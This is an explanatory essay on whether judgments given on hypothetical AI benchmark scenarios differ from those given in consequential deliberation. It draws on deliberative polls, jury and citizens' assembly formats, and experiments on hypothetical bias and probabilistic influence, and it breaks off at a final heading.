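# Hypothetical benchmark scenarios and consequential decisions in deliberation

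## How does deliberating over a benchmark item differ from deliberating over a real decision?

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear information and each other's reasons before giving a judgment. Juries deliberate over verdicts, and since the 1970s public bodies have convened randomly chosen citizens to deliberate over policy. More recently, researchers and companies have begun using deliberated judgments to check whether language models behave as people, on reflection, think they should. A juror knows that a defendant may go to prison, while someone discussing one of many test scenarios knows that nobody will act on that one answer. If this difference changes how hard people think or what they conclude, judgments on test scenarios may be a poor substitute for judgments on real decisions.

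### Human judgments as a yardstick

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for models. Moral and political questions lack the undisputed answer key that arithmetic questions have, so researchers give the same benchmark item (one question or scenario) to people and to a model and compare their answers. The human judgments used to score the model are called the value reference. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, give the usual reasoning that, without a ground truth about the right moral response, human judgment is the best available proxy. They call this comparison the gold standard but look for an alternative, because good human answers are slow and expensive to collect and AI-generated answers now contaminate online surveys. The estimates they cite for the share of compromised responses range from 30% to 90%.

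The human judgments used as a reference for values can be quite limited. For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 132 unpaid volunteers answered a short survey built on 20 scenarios. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses 500 items, each judged by three people from a pool of five, and warns against treating the majority label as universal moral truth.

A deeper worry is that a quick answer may not express a view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise this worry about the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their responses. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Other people weigh real considerations but form their preference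 on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one response is plainly better than another, but see a problem with value-laden questions, which are the ones a value reference is for.

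Deliberation looks like a remedy, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not test it. They propose repeating items and varying the wording to see which answers stay the same. Some evidence suggests that annotators can slow down without group discussion. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a mechanism that prompted workers to reflect on their own standpoint encouraged slower deliberation and more attention to other people's perspectives. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) argues for annotation tools that draw out the considerations behind a preference as well as the preference itself.

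The older argument for deliberated opinion, from political science, includes a claim about stakes. Ordinary citizens have little reason to study public questions because one opinion among millions is unlikely to change anything, a problem known as rational ignorance. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, argue that in a small deliberating group, each member can plausibly feel more consequential. On that account, people think harder partly because they have better information and partly because their voice seems to count. A labelling session can reproduce the information and the discussion, but it is much less clear that it can make participants feel their voice counts.

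### What a minipublic does

The group Fishkin and colleagues have in mind is a minipublic, a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who meet to deliberate on a public question. Organisers first invite a random sample of the population. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) outlines a procedure in which those who accept enter a second lottery for the seats. Many organisers balance the draw by age, gender, income or region because the people who accept are rarely representative of the population.

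Members then read a briefing on the competing positions, question experts, and talk in small groups under a trained moderator. Grönlund and Setälä explain in *Deliberative mini-publics* that how they finish depends on the format. A citizens' assembly typically has 50 to 160 members, meets for 20 to 30 days over a series of weekends, and votes in public on its recommendations. A deliberative poll brings together 100 to more than 1,000 people for two or three days and does not try to reach a group decision. Participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after, and the output is the change in their average answers.

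One definition that Grönlund and Setälä quote requires the discussions to be "consequential", but they also report that most minipublics only advise and that policymakers can easily dismiss their advice. A few authorities have committed in advance to follow the recommendations. Gdańsk, for instance, committed in some assemblies to carry out whatever a supermajority of members supported.

Deliberation takes time, which makes it hard to use on a long list of questions. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a much faster procedure, in which a language model drafts group statements and participants criticise and rank them. It still takes about 15 minutes per question, so a single group would take 250 hours to get through a thousand benchmark items.

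### DeliberationBench

A cheaper option is to reuse deliberations that have already taken place. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, March 2026) builds a benchmark from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Chatbots shift users' political views, and people disagree about which shifts are harmless, so the benchmark compares these shifts with what happens to people in balanced deliberation. A shift that resembles the effect of deliberation is, on the face of it, more acceptable than one that does not. For each of 65 policy proposals, the benchmark records which way and how far the average opinion moved when people deliberated, without specifying a correct opinion.

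To apply it, the researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals under one of 12 topics, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed the topic, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. Average views tended to move in the same direction as in the polls among those who discussed the topic, but not among those who talked about travel. However, deliberation had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and chatting with a model did not narrow it.

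The ratings from the people who chatted had no consequences beyond the study. Whether the deliberations that set the standard had consequences depends on the poll. More than half of the proposals come from a forum that Meta sponsored in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in four countries, 393 of them in the United States, spent a weekend online on 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should draw on a user's past conversations. Before the forum, Meta described it in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) as a source of feedback for its product and policy decisions. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the company later credited the results with shaping its user notifications, its approach to chatbot memory and a more neutral default style. This is Meta's own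 account, and it doesn't establish what the company would have built without the forum. Still, the participants had some reason to think that someone would use their answers.

Fishkin and colleagues describe the 2019 poll, America in One Room, in which 526 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend, shortly before the presidential primaries, to discuss taxes, health care, immigration and other issues. Candidates and policymakers were then debating the proposals, but the event was a field experiment with confidential questionnaires, and it could have affected policy only through politicians and voters who heard about the results. DeliberationBench uses this poll and the Meta polls as the same standard, and the models' influence tracked deliberation on both sets of questions. This result cannot settle whether stakes matter, because the polls also differed in subject and date, and some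 were held in person and others online.

### One question in two settings

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has stopped taking her medication and asks it to keep this private. Her brother, who shares the household account, later asks the chatbot whether she is all right, and it must decide whether to keep her secret. Questions like this are common in AI research. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) tests models on 270 scenarios about information shared in confidence among several parties, and *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) covers what an assistant may share with parents, partners and siblings.

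Suppose a regulator drafting rules for household assistants convenes an assembly of 100 citizens. The members meet over several weekends and hear from psychiatrists, privacy lawyers and engineers. One member tells her small group what happened when her son stopped his own treatment. The group drafts an exception for danger to life, argues about who would judge the danger, and votes. The regulator may adopt the recommendation, weaken it or ignore it. If it adopts the rule, members will live with it in their own homes.

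In a labelling session, the same story is item 23 of 40. Five people read four sentences on a screen, talk for a few minutes, and each mark "tell him" or "keep the secret" before moving on to item 24, which is about a whistleblower. The researchers add the answers to a value reference and compare several models with it. The brother is fictional, and the five people's answers don't change any chatbot.

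If the two groups reached opposite conclusions, the difference in stakes would be only one possible explanation, and "stakes" itself covers several things. The assembly also had more time, expert evidence and the freedom to write exceptions, any of which could explain the result.

### Five things that "having something at stake" runs together

*Consequentiality* is the degree to which an answer can affect what is actually done. While people deliberate, they can only go by *perceived consequentiality*, the degree to which they believe the answer can have an effect. The two can easily differ. The 150 members of France's climate convention deliberated with a pledge from Emmanuel Macron to pass on their proposals "unfiltered", but Grönlund and Setälä note that only a handful were adopted.

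*Pivotality* is the chance that one person's answer decides the group's result. Take a yes-or-no item with three annotators and a majority label. One annotator decides the label whenever the other two disagree, and if each of those two is equally likely to say yes or no, that happens half the time. In an assembly of 101 members, one vote decides only if the other 100 split exactly in half. Under the same assumption the chance is about 8%, and it drops to about 1% if each of the others has a 60% chance of voting yes. A deliberative poll has no vote to swing: one person among 393 who moves from 0 to 10 shifts the simple average by 0.025 points. So an annotator can have far more power over the result than an assembly member has, and the result may still lead nowhere. (These figures leave out persuasion. A member who changes ten minds in discussion has more influence than one vote.)

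*Personal stake* is what a participant stands to gain or lose from the outcome, and it is separate from influence. The woman in the story has a lot at stake in the chatbot's rule but no say over it. Jurors have a large say over a verdict that should not affect their own interests.

*Accountability* is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to others. Any group discussion creates some, since other members can ask for reasons. How much remains when people give their final answers depends on whether they vote openly or fill in a confidential form.

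The *realism of the description* is how closely a benchmark item resembles a situation people could face, including its details and unresolved questions. It does not indicate what will happen afterwards.

The table shows how these usually combine. Individual cases vary, labelling sessions most of all.

| Setting | Consequentiality | Pivotality | Personal stake | Accountability | Realism of the description |
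|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real jury | High; the court acts on the verdict | High, especially under a unanimity rule | Low; courts try to exclude people with an interest | To fellow jurors, rarely to outsiders | The actual case |
| Mock jury | None | Only over the group's own verdict | None | To fellow participants | From a page of text to a staged trial |
| Advisory assembly | Partial; authorities may ignore the advice | Low | Often present, as residents | To other members, often with a public vote | An actual policy question |
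| Deliberative poll | Depends on the sponsor | Very low | Often present, as citizens or users | During discussion; final answers are confidential | Actual proposals with briefing material |
| Benchmark labelling session | Usually none for a single answer | High over the label if few people judge each item | Usually none | Weak, unless people discuss or give reasons | Usually a short invented scenario |

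Jury experiments are unusually useful for isolating the effect of real consequences, because a real jury and a well-staged mock jury differ mainly in the first column, whereas an assembly and a labelling session differ in nearly every column.

### Vivid items and consequential ones

Realism is the easiest of the five to mistake for consequence, because both can make a question feel serious. A research team could give the brother a name and an unsteady voice, and set the conversation in a kitchen at midnight. The annotators might well find the item more gripping, but their answer would have no more consequences than before.

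Judgments about invented users can also help change the rules for a real product. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to review between 5 and 20 synthetic prompts, rank four possible responses to each one and explain their choices. OpenAI then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest. Participants did not have the hours of discussion that an assembly has, and OpenAI lists more time for deliberation among the improvements the method needs.

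Five months later, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used the same study's data as a value reference. It turned the data into 986 prompts with some 15,000 criteria for a good response, many of them in the participants' own words, and used these to score models. A participant's answer changes a model's score. It affects the models people use only if a developer later trains towards the score or uses it to choose which model to release.

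## Why would the chance of affecting an outcome change an answer?

Even when nobody will act on an answer, people may give it because it feels loyal or decent, or because it looks good to the researcher. An answer given for reasons like these, rather than for its effect on the outcome, is an *expressive answer*. A simple model shows when someone who cares about the outcome will still give one.

### Influence against satisfaction

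Take the benchmark item about the woman who has stopped her medication. Suppose a participant believes that a chatbot that tells the brother (answer A) would do more good than one that keeps the secret (answer B). She also likes saying "keep the secret", because it sounds principled. Let *v* be how much more she values outcome A than outcome B, *p* the amount by which answering A instead of B raises the chance of A, and *m* the satisfaction she gets from answering B. Answering A gains her *p* × *v* on average and costs her *m*, so she answers A only if

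*p* × *v* > *m*.

With *v* = 20 and *m* = 1, her answer changes at *p* = 0.05. If her answer shifts the probability by 0.10, her influence is worth 2 to her and she answers A. If the shift is 0.01, it is worth 0.2 and she answers B. At *p* = 0 she answers B however much she cares about the outcome. If *m* is also zero, the two answers leave her equally well off and the model makes no prediction.

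The switching point, *m*/*v*, differs from person to person, so a group's answers can shift gradually as *p* changes. Suppose *m* is 1 for everyone and *v* ranges evenly from 0 to 40. At *p* = 1, 97.5% answer A, compared with 75% at *p* = 0.1 and half at *p* = 0.05. At *p* = 0.025 nobody answers A, although they all prefer outcome A.

Real settings produce small probabilities too. The 8% chance of casting the deciding vote in an evenly split assembly of 101 falls to a *p* of 0.04 if the regulator is as likely to ignore the assembly as to follow it, and our participant still answers B. If she is instead one of three annotators, and their label has a one in 1,000 chance of changing any chatbot, *p* is 0.0005 and *v* would have to exceed 2,000. It could be that large, because a rule for a popular chatbot affects millions of people, and someone who counts the benefit to all of them has a far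 larger *v* than someone who thinks only of her own household.

The model doesn't imply that expressive answers are worse. If the answer she finds satisfying also leads to the outcome she prefers, *p* doesn't change her answer. If her satisfaction comes from being honest, the expressive answer is the sincere one.

### When any chance of influence is enough

Economists have studied this problem for decades because they use surveys to value things that have no market price, such as a protected wetland. They ask people whether they would pay a given sum for it, and critics object that nobody has to pay. Carson, Groves and List (2014) answer this objection in *Consequentiality* with a theory of the single yes-or-no vote. *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004), an earlier draft written with Mark Machina, sets out the argument as a series of propositions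 and contains the experimental figures given below.

The theory applies under these conditions:

- The voter cares about the result.
- The vote is on one proposal against the status quo.
- If the proposal goes through, everyone has to pay.
- More yes votes can raise the chance that it goes through, and never lower it.
- The vote affects no other decision.

Under these conditions, a truthful vote is best whenever it has any chance of affecting the outcome. When *m* is zero in the model above, the gain from answering A is *p* × *v*, which has the same sign as *v* for every positive *p*. A smaller *p* makes the vote matter less but never makes the false answer better. *Truth in Consequentiality* (Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau, 2012) gives a short formal proof along these lines.

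Carson, Groves and List (2013) show that the result also holds for an advisory vote, as long as the authority is more likely to act when enough people are in favour, and for a vote by a random sample rather than the whole population. It would therefore cover an assembly that votes yes or no on a single recommendation. They also relax the usual assumption that people maximise expected utility.

The guarantee disappears when an answer has no chance of affecting the outcome. Every answer then leaves the voter with the same outcome, so a truthful answer is no better for her than a false or random one. People may still answer truthfully out of habit, or because it takes less effort than making something up. Carson and colleagues claim only that economic theory gives no reason to expect truthful answers and no way to predict the direction of any error. They concede in a footnote that it isn't clear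 what a truthful answer is when the answer has no influence, and for practical purposes they treat the binding vote as the truth.

A voter's incentive to answer truthfully depends on the chance she thinks she has of affecting the outcome. Vossler and colleagues point out that someone who is certain the others already form a majority sees no chance of deciding a majority vote, and so has no incentive to vote truthfully, even if she is wrong about the others.

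Influence can also give people a reason to answer untruthfully when the other conditions fail. In some American school districts, voters who reject a funding measure can expect the district to propose a smaller one. A voter who prefers the smaller measure, but would still choose the larger one over nothing, has reason to vote against the larger one. Rating scales can similarly encourage exaggeration. If a sponsor will act on the average, a participant whose honest rating is 7, and who expects the others to average 4, can bring the average closer to 7 by answering 10. The theorem also doesn't cover rankings of several options, like the four responses that participants ranked in OpenAI's study.

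### A vote on baseball tickets

Carson and colleagues tested the theory in April 2001 at a sports card show in Tucson, Arizona. They paid visitors $10 to vote on whether to "fund" a small metal box called Mr. Twister. If more than half voted yes, everyone paid $10 and received a ticket stub from the baseball game at which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the world record for consecutive games played. Otherwise, nobody paid or received a stub. One of the researchers had collected the stubs around the ballpark, so there was hardly any other way to get one.

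In some groups, a successful vote always took effect. In others, it had an 80%, 50% or 20% chance of taking effect, which the researchers settled afterwards by rolling a ten-sided die. One group knew that its vote was hypothetical. In two other groups, the researchers deliberately broke the conditions for truthful voting. If the vote passed, everyone got a stub, and the die decided only whether they had to pay for it.

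| What happened if the vote passed | Voted yes | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone paid and got a stub | 45.8% | 96 |
| 80% chance that everyone paid and got a stub | 41.3% | 46 |
| 50% chance that everyone paid and got a stub | 48.1% | 52 |
| 20% chance that everyone paid and got a stub | 44.0% | 50 |
| Nothing | 60.3% | 58 |
| Everyone got a stub, with an 80% chance of paying | 58.2% | 55 |
| Everyone got a stub, with a 20% chance of paying | 71.4% | 49 |

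The yes share hardly changed as the chance of affecting the outcome rose from 20% to certainty, and the differences were well within what random variation would produce (p-value 0.92). The yes share in the hypothetical vote differed from that in the other four votes combined (p-value 0.04). Hypothetical answers were also noisier, meaning that age, income and dealing in sports cards predicted them less well. These results don't show whether the noise came from lack of effort.

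The last two rows show that giving a vote real consequences doesn't always bring its result closer to that of an ordinary binding vote. A yes vote there bought a stub at an expected price of $8 or $2, so people who would not have paid $10 had good reason to vote yes. The result of the $2 vote was further from that of the ordinary binding vote than the hypothetical result was.

The samples are small, and a rough calculation from the counts puts the gap between the hypothetical vote and the real ones anywhere from 1 to 29 percentage points. By the same calculation, the 20% vote and the certain one could differ by about 15 points, as much as the jump the researchers found at zero. So the experiment is better evidence for a jump at zero than for no change above it. It also didn't test any chance between zero and 20%, the range that would include a single benchmark label's chance of affecting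 an outcome.

The flat part is also odd. In an evenly split room of 51 people, one vote decides about 11% of the time, so a 20% chance that the result takes effect gives each voter a *p* of about 0.02. For a voter who would gain $5 from the deal, the expected value of her vote is then about 11 cents. Either the expressive value of a vote on ticket stubs is tiny, or people don't do this multiplication and treat any vote that might take effect as consequential.

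### Twelve votes on trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues studied a situation closer to an ordinary survey. In 2009, 220 people in Quebec City each voted yes or no on 12 projects to plant rows of trees on farmland, at a personal cost of 10 to 75 Canadian dollars. The researchers told everyone that policymakers would see the results.

In three of the four treatments participants could end up paying for real trees, out of C$100 in cash that they had received on arrival. The treatments differed in how votes led to planting:

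- *Independent lottery.* A 12-sided die picked one project, which then went ahead with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
- *Pooled lottery.* Each yes vote put a coloured chip in a bag and each no vote a black one, and a single draw settled the matter. The odds were the same as in the independent lottery, but it was harder to see that the 12 votes didn't interfere with one another.
- *Unknown rule.* Participants knew that their votes would help to decide which project went ahead, but not how.
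- *Survey only.* No project could go ahead as a direct result of the votes, and participants kept their C$50 whatever they answered. Any influence had to come through the policymakers.

The researchers used the pattern of votes to estimate how much people would pay. The three treatments with real payments gave statistically indistinguishable results. The survey gave higher values. For a roadside windbreak 600 metres long and three rows wide, the survey estimate was C$59.63, 32% more than the C$45.05 under the independent lottery.

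After the vote, participants rated on a six-point scale how much they believed public authorities would take their choices into account. In the survey treatment, 30 of the 55 chose "moderately" or higher. The other 25 had inflated the survey's values, and when the researchers excluded them, the difference from the real payments was no longer significant.

This is a problem for the theory of the single vote, which holds that any influence should be enough for people to answer truthfully. Only one of those 25 people had answered "not at all", and the other 24 believed that they had a weak or very weak influence. Vossler and colleagues conclude that truthful answers are possible if participants see more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This fits the model with an expressive benefit, in which an influence that is positive but smaller than *m* / *v* does not change the expressive answer.

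Other explanations are possible. "Very weakly" may be a polite way of saying "not at all". The survey didn't mention how the government would collect the money, so someone might have expected a yes vote to lead to trees without expecting to pay for them. When people answer a series of questions, the theory also requires that at most one project go ahead and that each vote affect only its own project. The ballots told participants to vote, in the words of Vossler and colleagues, "as if each was the only one presented", but the survey group saw no procedure that would make this believable. A benchmark would have the same difficulty, because someone who expects a developer to draw a general privacy rule from many items may answer the one about the brother with that rule in mind.

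The evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the evidence for the 32% gap. The researchers randomly assigned treatments but not beliefs, so people who trust the authorities to listen may differ from the others in other ways. Participants reported their beliefs only after voting. With 30 people left in the comparison, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two sets of values are equal.

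### Caring about duty as well as outcomes

Most people don't see ticket stubs and windbreaks as moral matters. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, study a decision that has a moral side. A person divides a sum of money between herself and a charity, knowing that her decision will take effect only with a certain probability. Otherwise, a fixed division that she can't influence applies.

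Someone who cares only about outcomes should give the same amount however likely her decision is to take effect, as long as the probability is above zero. Her decision matters only if it takes effect, so she should choose whatever would be best in that case. Lowering the probability reduces the expected cost of giving and the expected good it does by the same factor. Chen and Schonger prove this under a much weaker assumption than expected utility, roughly that people never turn down an option that gives them at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of outcome.

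Someone who cares only about duty shouldn't change her answer either. If she thinks she ought to give half, she gives half whether or not the decision will take effect. The result still holds when Chen and Schonger allow her to care about outcomes in cases where several choices satisfy her duty equally well.

A person who trades the two motives off against each other does change. Suppose she has €10, values each euro she keeps at 1, and feels that she ought to give €5. If she gives *d* euros, her discomfort at falling short is (5 − *d*)² / 4. With probability *p* that the decision takes effect, she maximises

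*p* × (10 − *d*) − (5 − *d*)² / 4,

and the best choice is *d* = 5 − 2*p*. She gives €3 when the decision is certain to take effect, €4 when the chance is one half, and nearly €5 when it is close to zero. The money leaves her pocket only if the decision takes effect, but she feels the discomfort as soon as she decides. This is the same conflict as in the yes-or-no model, with duty as the source of *m*.

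A lower chance of affecting the outcome can make a person more or less generous, depending on how much her duty requires her to give. If it requires more than she would give based on outcomes alone, she becomes more generous as that chance falls. Chen and Schonger show that the effect can go the other way when preferences are more complicated.

In their laboratory experiment, participants sealed their decision in an envelope, and a public random draw decided whether the researchers would open it or shred it unread. Participants therefore couldn't impress the experimenter with a decision that didn't count. They gave 25% of the money on average when the chance of opening was 15 in 16, and 38% when it was 3 in 16. The experiment had only 71 participants, and the main regression was significant only at the 10% level, though a test of medians gave a p-value of 0.04.

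The online version had about 900 participants, and the probability that a decision would take effect ranged from 100% down to 1%. Average donations rose from 18% to 27% as the probability fell. The increase was significant at the 5% level, but the probability explained less than 1% of the variation between people. The researchers could also see every online decision, including those that never took effect.

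Chen and Schonger tested a rival explanation, that participants might want the charity to receive a certain amount on average and so give more to make up for the chance that their gift would not go through. They varied what the charity received if a decision didn't take effect. When it received nothing, participants who were compensating would give more as the probability of their decision taking effect fell. When it received the whole sum, they would give less. In the laboratory, people gave more in both cases.

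The extra generosity may not come from duty at all. Someone who enjoys feeling generous would also pledge more when the donation will probably never happen, because they get the feeling at little expected cost. Chen and Schonger distinguish duty from self-image in theory, but we can't tell which is the motive from the donations alone. The difference matters a great deal for a value reference. Answers that are unlikely to affect the outcome show people's principles with less interference from self-interest if the motive is duty, but show what people like to think of themselves if it is self-image.

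An audience can reverse the pattern. Chen and Schonger describe an experiment by Andreoni and Bernheim in which the recipients were in the room, and people became more generous as their decisions became more likely to take effect. People got credit for a generous decision mainly when it took effect. So changing the chance that a decision takes effect can also change how accountable people are for it, unless the experiment is designed to separate the two.

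The contrast with the ticket stubs makes sense if expressive motives are stronger for charity than for baseball souvenirs. It also suggests that answers to moral questions are the most likely to change gradually with the chance of affecting the outcome, rather than only when that chance is zero. Chen and Schonger cite two studies of real decisions that fit this idea. Ethnic groups whose members were less likely to be called to donate bone marrow signed up more readily as donors, and prospective parents became more likely to choose abortion as a diagnosis of Down syndrome moved from hypothetical to actual. But people could change their minds in both settings, and nobody assigned the probabilities at random.

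Researchers often let people make many choices and then carry out one at random, as Vossler and colleagues did with their 12-sided die. This doesn't distort the answers of people who care only about outcomes. But according to Chen and Schonger, it overstates generosity when people also act out of duty, and raising the stakes doesn't fix this. If they are right, even the "real" values for the Quebec trees may be somewhat too high.

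### Hypothetical bias and its corrections

*Hypothetical bias* is the gap between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice takes effect. Most of the evidence concerns spending. People usually overstate what they would pay, but not always. Carson and colleagues cite a very large meta-analysis in which survey values were on average slightly lower than values inferred from people's behaviour. Those surveys may have had some influence on policy, so the result doesn't contradict laboratory findings about questions that clearly had no influence.

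Researchers have developed several corrections. *Cheap talk* is a short text that warns people about the tendency to overstate and asks them to avoid it. Under a *solemn oath*, participants promise to answer honestly. In *certainty adjustment*, people rate how sure they are after answering, and the researcher counts an unsure yes as a no. Loomis (2014) concluded in a review that certainty scales can bring stated values down to the level of actual cash contributions. A later meta-analysis by Penn and Hu also supported corrections. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer Spending Surveys May Not Tell Real Story*, one approach reduced the difference between hypothetical and real spending by 95%, and Penn said the evidence supported cheap talk, which some earlier studies had put in doubt.

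All of these corrections assume that people have a bias to correct. Chopra and Vossler (2024), in *Are we doing more harm than good?*, note that most respondents to surveys about public goods seem to believe their answers have consequences. They tested the three corrections on hypothetical choices and on choices with real payments, where the conditions for truthful answers held. The oath lowered stated values in the hypothetical setting, as intended, but raised them by more than 30% when the payments were real. With real payments, cheap talk left the average unchanged but created a large difference between men and women. Certainty adjustment sharply lowered values in both settings, even though the answers with real payments had no hypothetical bias.

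Chopra and Vossler recommend screening questions so that researchers can apply a correction only to the people who need it. The same problem would arise in a labelling session if some participants thought a company would act on their answers and others thought nobody would, because giving everyone the same instruction could improve some answers and distort the rest.

### Doubts about delivery

People can believe that their answer will influence a decision without believing that the decision will work. Sun and Vásquez build a theory on this distinction in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*. They start with survey respondents who say they would pay little or nothing because they don't trust the government to deliver. Researchers usually class these answers as protests and drop them, but Sun and Vásquez argue that they can be rational.

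Suppose a woman would pay $100 to restore a wetland if the restoration were certain, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that the government will collect the money and restore nothing. If she is risk-neutral, the proposal is worth $60 to her, so she votes no at a price of $75. In general, a risk-neutral person's stated value is the full value multiplied by (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of failure as that person sees it. The woman has answered truthfully about the proposal as she understands it, but a researcher who assumes she was valuing a certain restoration will underestimate what it is worth to her.

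Here a stronger belief in consequences makes the measurement problem worse. Someone who regards the survey as an idle exercise can say what the wetland would be worth if everything went well, but someone who expects to pay has to allow for failure. Sun and Vásquez propose to separate the wetland's value from this allowance by pairing a field survey with an experiment in which the researchers set the chance of failure themselves. They have a theory and a research design, but the empirical application is still in progress.

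The same difficulty can arise with moral and political recommendations. An assembly member might think that a chatbot should break a confidence when someone's life is in danger, but still vote against the rule because she expects companies to use it as an excuse to share far more private information. An annotator who takes the scenario at face value would leave that worry out. The annotator's answer may therefore be closer to the moral principle but a worse guide to policy.

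### From payments to moral judgments

Nearly all these results come from people deciding whether to spend money on something, and some of the results depend on that. When a payment becomes hypothetical, saying yes no longer costs anything, so more people say yes. Most benchmark items have no such cost. The annotator pays nothing whether the chatbot tells the brother or keeps the secret, so there is no reason to expect a bias of 32%, or a bias towards either answer. The corrections don't obviously transfer either, because cheap talk warns people against overstating what they would pay.

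Payment studies also have a benchmark, the choice people make with real money. Carson and colleagues could treat the binding vote as the truth because they wanted to know what people would pay. It is less clear that the answer with consequences should be the standard for a moral judgment, because a person may judge more impartially when she has nothing to lose.

The donation experiments come closer, since they involve duty and a benefit to other people, but the giver still spends her own money. When Chen and Schonger raised the chance that a decision would take effect, they raised both the participant's influence over the charity's income and the risk to her own money. The ticket vote and the Quebec study have the same feature. None of them isolates the case of someone whose answer decides what happens to other people and costs her nothing.

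The logic of the models doesn't depend on money. If giving an answer is satisfying in itself, that satisfaction can determine which answer is chosen when the chance of affecting the outcome is small enough. Payment experiments can't measure how strong this satisfaction is for moral questions, or which answers it favours.

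## Do people think harder when the outcome is real, and does it help?

The models of influence and satisfaction describe someone who already knows what she thinks and only has to decide what to say. Rational ignorance arises earlier, while people are still forming their views. If Fishkin and colleagues are right that small groups reduce it, members of such groups should put in more *effort* by spending more time, taking in more of the evidence and considering more arguments.

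More effort doesn't guarantee a better judgment. Someone who has misunderstood a problem can spend an hour on it and reach the same wrong answer, and someone who has already taken a side can spend the hour collecting reasons for it. Effort and the quality of judgment are therefore worth measuring separately.

### A month's income for a right answer

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems on which most people make well-known mistakes, and varied how much a right answer could earn. Every student first answered two questions for no bonus. They then answered two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30), which is typical of laboratory experiments, or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers assigned the two bonuses at random,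 so differences between those groups can be attributed to the size of the bonus. The questions without a bonus always came first, which may have affected the answers to them.

There were four kinds of problem:

- *Cognitive Reflection Test.* A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The ball costs 5.
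- *Base rates.* One in 100 women screened has breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. How likely is a woman with a positive result to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so the answer is about 8%. Most people guess far higher.
- *Wason selection task.* Four cards have a number on one side and a colour on the other. They show 3, 8, green and brown. Which ones do you need to turn over to check that every even-numbered card is green? The answer is 8 and brown, but people often pick 8 and green.
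- *Anchoring.* Students said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to get from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below an arbitrary number, and then estimated it. The arbitrary number tends to pull the estimate towards it.

The base-rate and card problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one. The intuitive base-rate problem used counts of women instead of percentages, and the intuitive card problem used under-age drinkers instead of coloured cards. The table gives averages calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

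| Problem | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Correct, no bonus | Correct, small bonus | Correct, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Cards, intuitive | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |
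| Anchoring | 98 | 121 | – | – | – |

The small bonus had no detectable effect on how long students spent. The large one raised response times by 39% on average, but it produced a significant gain in accuracy over the small bonus only on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Anchoring has no percentage because the researchers measured how much the arbitrary number shifted the estimates. Raising that number by 60 raised the average estimate by about 29 with the small bonus and 30 with the large one.

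The evidence against an improvement is stronger for the abstract problems, where the data rule out a gain of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. On the intuitive problems, the true gain could be as large as 14 points for the cards and 18 for the base rates. Even so, the results differed from the forecasts of a panel of 68 researchers and Harvard students, who had predicted that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

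Enke and colleagues think most of these problems require the right way of looking at them, which extra effort doesn't easily provide. The bat-and-ball problem is an exception, since anyone who adds up the two prices will see that the tempting answer is wrong. In the base-rate problem, people can't see the mistake unless they know how to combine the figures. Among students with the same bonus, those who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Confidence hardly rose with the bonus either, perhaps because students sensed that the extra time wasn't helping or because they were already sure of themselves.

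The experiment tests whether people reason badly because they aren't trying. It doesn't test consequentiality, because the students had a personal stake but their answers affected nobody else. They mostly had enough motivation on these problems. A month's income didn't give them a method for solving them, and it's hard to see how believing that a company might use their answers would. Group discussion could help more, because one member who sees how to approach a problem can explain it to the others.

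### Labelling tumour cells

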